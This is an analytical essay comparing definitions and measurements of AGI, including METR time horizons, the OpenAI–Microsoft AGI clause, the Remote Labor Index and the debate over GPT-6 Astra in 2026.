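After ten hours, the static system's learning ratio is 0 and the learning system's is 0.5, because the learning system gained 10 points and the employee gained 20. Both systems fall short of the threshold, even though the static system still produces better work than the employee.

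The static system may also be the better purchase. If each system writes 100 drafts and receives one hour of feedback a week, the learning system matches the static one's weekly output of good drafts in week 25. Because it produced fewer in the earlier weeks, its total doesn't catch up until about week 53, assuming it stays at 90. An employer with a six-month project should therefore choose the static system, which would produce more good drafts in that time.

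Developers could inflate the ratio by making a system start badly, so evaluators should require a minimum final score too. The measure also ignores how much computing a system uses. In a later essay, Patel imagines a model that builds a simulation of its job and practices there. Such a system could practice all night without using any of its supervisor's time, which seems acceptable if evaluators report its computing use separately.

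A system that started at 95 would have almost nothing left to learn, so a low ratio would be unfair. Evaluators could solve this by changing the job partway through, as *Continual Learning Bench* does with its database. Suppose the client adopts a new house style after hour 40, which lowers every score in the table by 20 points. At their earlier rates, the employee would recover in 10 hours and the learning system in 20, while the static system would stay at 55.

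## Working for long periods without interruption

An assistant that never improves may still be worth employing if it can work alone for long enough, and some definitions of AGI use that ability as the criterion. In July 2025, Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter and software company Every, proposed in its *Toward a Definition of AGI* that AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep an agent running continuously.

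Shipper compares AI to a child whose caregivers leave it alone for longer and longer. An early coding assistant built on GPT-3 could finish the line a programmer was typing. ChatGPT could produce a full reply, and by mid-2025 tools such as Claude Code could work for 5 to 20 minutes without interruption.

### An agent worth leaving on

Shipper thinks people would leave an agent on only if it had five abilities to some extent:

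- learning from experience without being prompted
- storing, retrieving and forgetting information over long periods
- setting useful goals and pursuing them for days, weeks or months
- contacting the user when it has news or a question, and accepting interruptions
- working reliably enough that users trust it not to cause harm or make costly mistakes

He deliberately sets no standard for any of them. Instead of running five separate tests, he looks at whether the user decides to leave the agent on, which anyone can observe.

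The meaning of "continuously" for a language model is less clear, because an agent that runs all day is a harness that sends the model one request after another and compacts the history. If the harness ran the agent only every ten minutes to check for new email, the user might notice no difference. Shipper wants agents that keep thinking and acting between a user's messages, so the email agent should probably count as continuous.

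A change in price can determine whether a system meets Shipper's threshold, even if its ability stays the same. The newsletter Latent Space estimates that GPT-6 can do a certain two-day engineering job for $100, while a person would cost $200 to $1,000 a day. The $100 works out to about $2 an hour if the agent runs day and night. Suppose the work it finds to do overnight is worth $1.50 an hour. Its owner should then switch it off. If the price halves, the owner should leave it on, and the same model would count as AGI.

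Shipper calls the threshold irreversible because nobody can uninvent such an agent. But if computing became more expensive, owners would have a reason to switch their agents off. Evaluators could keep price changes from affecting whether the threshold has been met by using a fixed reference price. They would also have to specify the type of owner, because a trading firm may find all-night work for an agent years before a retired teacher does.

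One of Shipper's readers objected that servers and refrigerators are always on too. Refrigerators are not agents, but a simple program that watches a network for intruders and responds to them can count as one. Such a program can be well worth running continuously even if it lacks most of the five abilities, so continuous running is weak evidence of general intelligence unless the agent also does a wide range of work.

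An agent can also run for a long time without succeeding. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes how an AI running a small San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Shipper's criterion handles this case better than a measure of running time alone would, because losses on that scale are an economic reason to turn the agent off.

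Stopping early can be the better choice. Huxiu reports that OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. A definition based only on uninterrupted work would rank the older model higher.

### Systems that can be restarted or copied

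Peter Kahl (2026) requires continuity of the system itself. Under his "Ontological Continuity Condition", a system must have an identity that it could lose, and it must not be interchangeable with the system that exists after a reset. A single process must also settle the system's competing aims over time, so that the system's past is part of how it now deliberates. Kahl concludes that current AI systems do not meet these requirements, because people can restart, copy and correct them from outside.

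An agent that a company left on for a year, with a backup every night, could therefore satisfy Shipper and fail Kahl's condition.

The condition does not measure intelligence. Suppose a system met it, and an engineer then secretly made a complete backup, including everything the system had learned. People could now restart or copy the system, so it would no longer qualify, even though it would answer every question as it had before.

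Kahl largely accepts this. He treats the ability to adapt with limited resources as necessary for AGI but not enough, and says that without continuity, claims of AGI describe growing general competence. He wants to identify agency that matters for governance. If one copy of a system makes a promise and its operator then starts a thousand more, it is hard to say which of them the promise binds. This problem is relevant to a regulator deciding whether a system can bear responsibility.

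Kahl's condition is more useful as a criterion for responsibility than as a definition of AGI, because regulators have just as much reason to care about systems that fail it. A capable system that anyone can copy may do more damage than one that exists only once, and developers may keep the power to restart and correct a system because that makes it safer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks rather than the length of runs. An AI's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures difficulty, since agents that complete a task typically do so several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could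 solve them at once.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. One task, described by Understanding AI, is to write custom code for graphics chips in a program for trade executions without breaking its existing functions. It takes programmers about eight hours.

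A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people complete a task in one, two and four hours, its length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, with six separate runs per task, and checks the runs for cheating. The suite has 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

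*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time people need and *β* controls how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. To find the 80 percent horizon, METR looks for the task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent.

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

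If AGI required a time horizon of one eight-hour working day at 50 percent success, Opus 4.6 would pass according to the best estimate. But the interval around that estimate includes values below eight hours, so the result would be uncertain.

### Too few long tasks

The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks, and models now complete many of them. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human completion times. The rest had estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

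In June METR ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

With so few informative tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' results less.

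The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out failed attempts, much as ARC Prize's baseline leaves out players who never finished a level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that counting failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would turn 12 hours into roughly 15 to 18. METR suspects that its human times are instead too long, because its testers lack background knowledge of each task and so probably take longer than someone who already works on the project.

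The growth rate is more secure. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

### Fifty percent or ninety-five

A time horizon defines AGI only when someone chooses both a length and a success rate. The choice of rate can change the result greatly. Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but 70 minutes at 80 percent.

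Huxiu names no source for its Astra figures, and they did not come from METR's original chart, which ended with Mythos Preview four months before Astra's release. There is also reason to doubt that they describe Astra. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, well above Huxiu's 70 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index to estimate that the best models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1.

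Whichever model the pair of figures describes, it can illustrate the choice of success rate. Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

At 80 percent, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/4. The 80 percent horizon here is about a tenth of the 50 percent one, which makes *β* about 0.59. At 95 percent, the fraction is 1/19 and the calculated horizon is about five minutes. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-5, using the 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes that the forum user tdko recorded when METR published its result. The last three rows are extrapolated from the two above them.

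| Success rate | GPT-5 | Figures reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90 percent (extrapolated) | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95 percent (extrapolated) | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99 percent (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

The newer model's lead shrinks from a factor of five to almost nothing, and at a 99 percent success rate the newer model falls behind. That reversal is probably an artifact of fitting a separate slope to each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves usually predict results better when all models share one slope, and with a shared slope, one model's lead over another is the same at every success rate.

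They also found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time needed has little relation to how hard the task is for AI. The five-minute figure falls in that range, so it is only a rough indication. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

The choice of success rate can move the date of AGI by years. The gap between a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success and a 70-minute horizon at 80 percent is about 3.4 doublings. In METR's first dataset, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a definition requiring 80 percent success would be met about two years later than one requiring 50 percent. Requiring 95 percent would add more than four years. At the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon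 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the delays would be a little over one year and about two and a half years. These estimates assume that horizons grow equally fast at every success rate, as METR expects.

People also fail these tasks, so a 50 percent success rate is not as low a standard for a worker as it sounds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a curve that another researcher fitted to people's results, on which success declines even more gradually with task length than it does for leading models. On that curve, people's 80 percent horizon would be about a twentieth of their 50 percent horizon. A definition based on human ability should therefore set its success rate by what people achieve on the same tasks, instead of requiring 95 percent only of machines.

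Among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for GPT-5, requiring four successes in a row would cut its horizon to about an eighth. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the same requirement divided horizons by only about 2.3 to 2.4 on average across models.

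If a worker reliably does half the jobs and never manages the others, an employer who knows which are which can easily use that worker, but a worker who fails at random has to be checked every time. METR's 50 percent horizon can't distinguish these two cases, so a definition built on it should also include how often repeated runs of the same task agree.

### Whether long tasks measure endurance

A model's horizon doesn't necessarily show how well it keeps working as a task goes on. Some analysts have inferred that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, because the measured failure rate falls with task length. Zhao shows that the curve can't support this inference.

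Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance in each hour of a hard one, with equal numbers of both. It fails 30 percent of one-hour tasks and 47 percent of two-hour tasks. Treating the longer tasks as continuations of the shorter ones would suggest that its failure rate fell from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second. The rate appears to fall, even though the agent is no more reliable on either kind of task, because more of the hard tasks fail in the first hour and most of those remaining are easy.

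To measure endurance directly, Zhao gave two openly available reasoning models the same problems in shorter and longer versions. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of this drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. A model that can do each part of a job may therefore do those parts worse when given the whole job at once.

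These problems were artificial, but the results support testing long tasks in full. An evaluator who multiplied a model's success rates on short tasks would probably overestimate its success on a long one.

### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Most jobs have neither, and they often depend on conversations and knowledge that are never written down. METR acknowledges this, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

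In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updates the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

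Naam argues that the difference between clean and messy work is enormous. He compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. For the same models at 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

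Part of that difference may come from the choice of success rate. Staff can ask for things no one could do, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam also derived his estimates by converting an index score into hours, so they are not METR's own measurements. Neither point is likely to explain the whole factor of 33.

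Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoids the conversion by giving six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

METR's main reply is that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different starting points, so a field that lags may catch up. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't justify defining AGI by the software figure, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A definition based on duration would therefore need a minimum horizon in every field it covers.

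## Economic definitions and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, contained a nearly identical sentence. Until April 2026, the arrival of AGI could therefore have changed who was entitled to technology and payments worth billions of dollars.

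### What counts as most work

The charter doesn't explain how to measure "most". Evaluators could count occupations, hours or wages, and the choice can change the answer. In an invented economy, 100 people work the same hours across ten occupations. Six are office occupations, which employ 40 people at $50 an hour. The other four, which include nursing and plumbing, employ 60 people at $25 an hour. A system that outperforms people in every office occupation but can't do any of the others would cover 60% of occupations and about 57% of wages, but only 40% of hours.

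| Measure of work | Share the system can do |
|---|---|
| Occupations | 60 percent |
| Hours | 40 percent |
| Wages | 57 percent |

This system qualifies as AGI if evaluators count occupations or wages, but not if they count hours. The system itself also affects wages. If competition from it lowers office pay to $30 an hour, office work falls to 44 percent of all wages, and the system no longer qualifies even though its abilities haven't changed. Evaluators could avoid this by using wages from a fixed year, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025.

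Whether physical work counts matters even more. The charter doesn't exclude it, but Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks. If only the office work counted, the invented system would pass on every measure. Fortune's version also requires a system only to match a person at the tasks, while the charter requires it to outperform people.

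"Humans" could mean typical adults, typical workers in each occupation or the best workers. The typical worker in each occupation is the most natural reading for an economic definition, because employers compare a system with the people they could hire. Even then, "outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation system that makes slightly more mistakes than a human translator but costs a hundredth as much is better on cost and worse on quality.

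OpenAI has also varied the wording. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". A system that works only after a person has divided the job into steps might be automated but would hardly be highly autonomous.

The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, changed the charter's plural "systems" to a singular. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it as defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system". Under the charter, a collection of specialized programs might qualify if together they could do most work, but the contract seems to require one system that can do all of that work.

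### From a board's judgment to a date

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing but did not want to shift its focus to building a product, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The license would not cover AGI, which OpenAI wanted its nonprofit parent to control on behalf of humanity.

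OpenAI let its nonprofit's board decide when the company had attained AGI. The board had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement in November 2023. Any system the board judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle.

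A confidential 2023 agreement added a financial condition. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform people, so profit alone would not have been enough.

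The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' earnings. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had not found the cap very restrictive, and called it "larger than 90% of public companies" in a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings. Using the same figure in the definition of AGI protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. Protecting Microsoft in this way is a sensible purpose for a contract, but it has little to do with how intelligent a system is.

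It is unclear how much the profit condition limited the board. Fortune describes the decision to declare AGI as OpenAI's alone before October 2025, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement under which, once OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. However, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so it had less to lose than before.

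Even so, a lot of money depended on the panel. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports a revenue share of 20 percent, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion. If the share applied to all of that revenue, OpenAI would have saved about $4 billion for each year sooner that the panel verified AGI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for not publishing the panel's members or criteria. It also notes that both chief executives had dismissed the concept. OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that a company crediting itself with an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

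A contract can still set a threshold when progress is gradual. The lack of published criteria is a more serious defect, because nobody outside the companies could have predicted or checked the panel's verdict.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

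| Version | What decided the matter | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public account in 2023 | The judgment of its nonprofit board | Microsoft would have had no license to the AGI system |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in 2024 | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, as well as outperforming people | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 agreement | A panel's verification of OpenAI's declaration | Exclusivity, the revenue share and access to research methods |
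| April 2026 agreement | Fixed dates, 2030 and 2032 | Nothing in the announced terms |

OpenAI's statement five months later that Astra might mark AGI's arrival therefore did not reduce its payments to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, the same statement could have been the first step towards ending them.

### Who has the authority to declare AGI

A board or panel named in a contract can settle what the two companies owe each other, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else, including governments and rival companies.

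The board had a conflict of interest because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft's license. OpenAI tried to limit this conflict by having a majority of directors who held no shares. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, told VentureBeat that the board also had a legal duty to its mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. That duty might have led it to declare AGI sooner, since OpenAI planned to keep AGI out of commercial hands.

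Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected that debating who should decide lends legitimacy to the claim that AGI is possible. But the companies had already made their rights depend on AGI, so they needed a way to settle disagreements about it whether or not it arrived.

The courts have not supplied a test for AGI either. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, and AGI came up throughout the trial because it is part of OpenAI's mission. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. She treated it as a dispute about broken promises, which the jury could settle without deciding whether any system was AGI.

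OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes how the nonprofit appoints and replaces the company's directors, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI. Without the contract's trigger, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI is only a public claim, and its credibility depends on the evidence OpenAI provides.

### Profit as a measure of AGI

Profit has practical advantages over the charter's definition. Auditors can check it, and a listed company has to publish it. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* points out that if OpenAI went public, anyone could follow its progress towards the target every quarter. A developer can also train a model to do well on published exam questions, but profit is hard to fake this way because customers will eventually stop paying for a product that only does well on them.

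The reported wording has only part of that advantage, because auditors can't audit the "ability to generate" profits in the future the way they can add up profits a company has already made. Someone would have to forecast sales, prices and costs, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had reasons to prefer different forecasts.

Profit alone is also a poor measure of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues made this objection using the example of the iPhone, and it is stronger against a target for total profits, because a company can reach one by waiting. A program that only placed advertisements and made a profit of $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years without improving. The reported agreement avoided this problem if it also required the system to outperform people at most valuable work.

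Even with that requirement added, the definition excludes a general system that earns too little. Suppose a system can do a billion hours of skilled work a year and costs its owner $5 an hour to run. With no competitors, the owner charges $20 an hour, makes $15 billion a year in profit and reaches $100 billion in just under seven years. Then a rival releases an equally good system, and the price falls to $6. The owner now makes $1 billion a year and would need a century to reach the target, although the system does the same work.

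Profit also depends on spending decisions. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, but in late 2024 it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A company can postpone profit for years by spending its income on the next model, or bring it forward by cutting research. Because profit reflects competition and business strategy as well as what a system can do, it is not a valid measure of intelligence. That flaw matters much less for dividing money between two investors' claims, which was the condition's main use.

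### Testing paid work directly

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work by giving it real freelance projects. Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, helped create both this index, which measures economic value, and a separate AGI score that leaves it out.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes an index of 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The work includes architecture, video animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent must complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare the result with the work of a professional who was paid for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

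The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. This makes the index harder to game than an exam with an answer key, although evaluators may disagree about the quality of an animation.

The Decoder reported the results from mid-2026, and Anthropic published the score for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model that November.

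| Agent | Automation rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of the increase may come from the stronger agent software that the Center for AI Safety used to run GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's table also gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

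Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, so it falls short of "most" even within this collection. A score above 50 percent would not necessarily mean most of the work by value, because the automation rate counts every project equally. Scale AI, which helped create the index, gives the median project's value as $200, and The Decoder puts the total value at $144,000. The cheaper half of the projects can therefore be worth at most $24,000 (120 times $200). A system that completed only that half would have an automation rate of 50 percent but cover no more than 17 percent of the total value.

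The index is stricter than the charter in that a perfect score is far above what any individual could achieve. No freelancer could do professional work in all 23 fields, and an excellent animator might fail every architecture project. Even a second professional hired for the same animation might not match the first one's work, so a fair human baseline would need several professionals to attempt each project.

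In other respects the index is much narrower than the economy. It covers only remote work, which leaves out nurses, cooks and electricians. Scale AI chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and have a clear brief, price and deliverable. Many employees spend much of their time on work with none of these, such as finding out what a client wants, settling a disagreement between colleagues or deciding which project to start.

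Because the projects are self-contained, an agent can also do well on the index without learning anything from one project that it could use in the next. A designer who has worked for the same client for three years knows which colors the client hates and why the last campaign failed. A system that completed all 240 projects would show that AI can do a wide range of freelance work, but evaluators would still need evidence from longer jobs and other occupations before calling it AGI under the charter.

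Clients can benefit from an agent long before it meets the charter's standard. Suppose a client would pay a person $200 for a project, and having an agent try it first costs $50, including the time to check the result. If the agent fails, the client still has to hire the person. Trying the agent first saves money on average if it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. The average cost would be about $218 at Fable 5's success rate of 16.1 percent, and about $167 at Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent.

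## One model judged by many definitions: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two executives raised the question of whether it was AGI. Critics, consultants and researchers answered using different definitions. Some of their disagreement comes from those definitions, and some arises because nobody had run certain tests. A client can decide whether an agent is worth hiring without settling whether it is AGI.

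### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the first claim at a press briefing for the launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

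Brockman was vaguer when reporters pressed him, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The New Stack, as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to meet most people's threshold for AGI.

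On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and added that 400,000 more were coming. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Fortune's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) explains why investors reacted so little to the post.

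A speaker's financial interest is a reason to ask what test supports a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web says Brockman did use a definition, the one in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's actual standard is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In his reported remarks, Brockman cites no measurement against either standard.

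If strong results across many benchmarks made Astra AGI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 would have a good claim too. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and Astra scores 61.2. Fable 5.1 also leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 65.0 to 57.2 percent.

### The AGI Society's comparison

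Neither executive had named a test, so AGI Society, which is linked to an AGI research conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. It published the comparison on September 10. The tests range from Turing's imitation game to Atari games, robot control and driving. One, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, places an agent in a series of automatically generated environments and is meant to work for agents of any speed or ability.

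Astra has direct results on some newer benchmarks. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. These results are hard to call passes or failures because nobody has set a score on any of these benchmarks at which a system counts as AGI. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, and Astra beat it on nearly every level.

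For some older tests, the comparison relies on evidence from other models. It lists "Prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A system passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers cannot explain through its design. That condition made sense when programmers wrote every rule, but nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Its designers may be unable to explain even an ordinary paragraph, so passing the test is weak evidence of originality.

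Other abilities on the list were not tested directly on Astra. For example, OpenAI's launch results include no tasks that require a robot, so they provide no evidence about the coffee test. A fair table has to distinguish untested abilities from failed tests.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's abilities, such as finding the Navier–Stokes proof. The same warning applies to the society's own "Prior GPT evidence". GPT-4.5's result on the Turing test depended on its instructions. A newer model would probably pass with suitable instructions, but that would have to be tested.

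### The verdicts side by side

OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026), even though its charter's definition of AGI is the one we would most expect it to test. The nearest substitute is the Remote Labor Index, on which Anthropic later put Astra at about 21 percent.

In the table, "missing" means that neither OpenAI's launch post nor AGI Society's summary of the evidence includes the result needed.

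| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Missing, though earlier GPT models passed | Probably met |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | On launch day, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any | Not met |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Missing: percentiles among skilled adults on a broad set of tasks | Undetermined |
| AGI score of 100 | Missing, but learning seems to end with the session | Probably not met |
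| Learning as efficiently as people | 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | One necessary test passed with the adapter |
| Patel's 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Missing: trials in whole jobs | Not shown |
| Shipper's agent worth leaving on | Missing: owners' decisions and costs | Undetermined |
| Time horizon of one working day | Missing, apart from an unsourced report of 12 hours at 50 percent success | Undetermined |
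| OpenAI's charter | No GDPval result; about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index | Not shown |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Forrester's own assessment | Met, according to Forrester |

The only clear "yes" comes from the organization that wrote the definition and did the grading. Most of the other rows are uncertain because the evidence is missing. Huxiu describes six representative tests as pointing to six different conclusions, which makes the definitions sound more contradictory than they are, since several have never been applied to Astra.

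Evaluators could fill some of the gaps quickly. For example, they could read Astra a story, wait 48 hours and ask about the plot in a new session. Other tests, such as trials in whole jobs, would take months.

The definitions conflict most sharply over whether a model must keep what it learns after a session ends. Astra plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than the human baseline, but Forrester finds that its learning "dies with the run". Huxiu makes the same complaint about the notation Astra invented to keep track of the games, which it used once and could not build on in later tasks. Toby Walsh told ACS that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI, namely adaptive efficiency and reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Astra can therefore do almost perfectly on the games and still fall short of a definition that includes lasting memory.

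OpenAI describes a partial remedy in its coding product, Codex, where an experimental feature lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills and search the earlier text. Compaction alone could lose details such as why an attempted repair had failed. The feature should help Astra on long projects, but it would not raise the AGI score if graders treated the notes as an external tool.

Brockman would count the notes as memory. He told Stratechery that whether a system's memory is in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but he didn't cite a test showing that Astra meets it.

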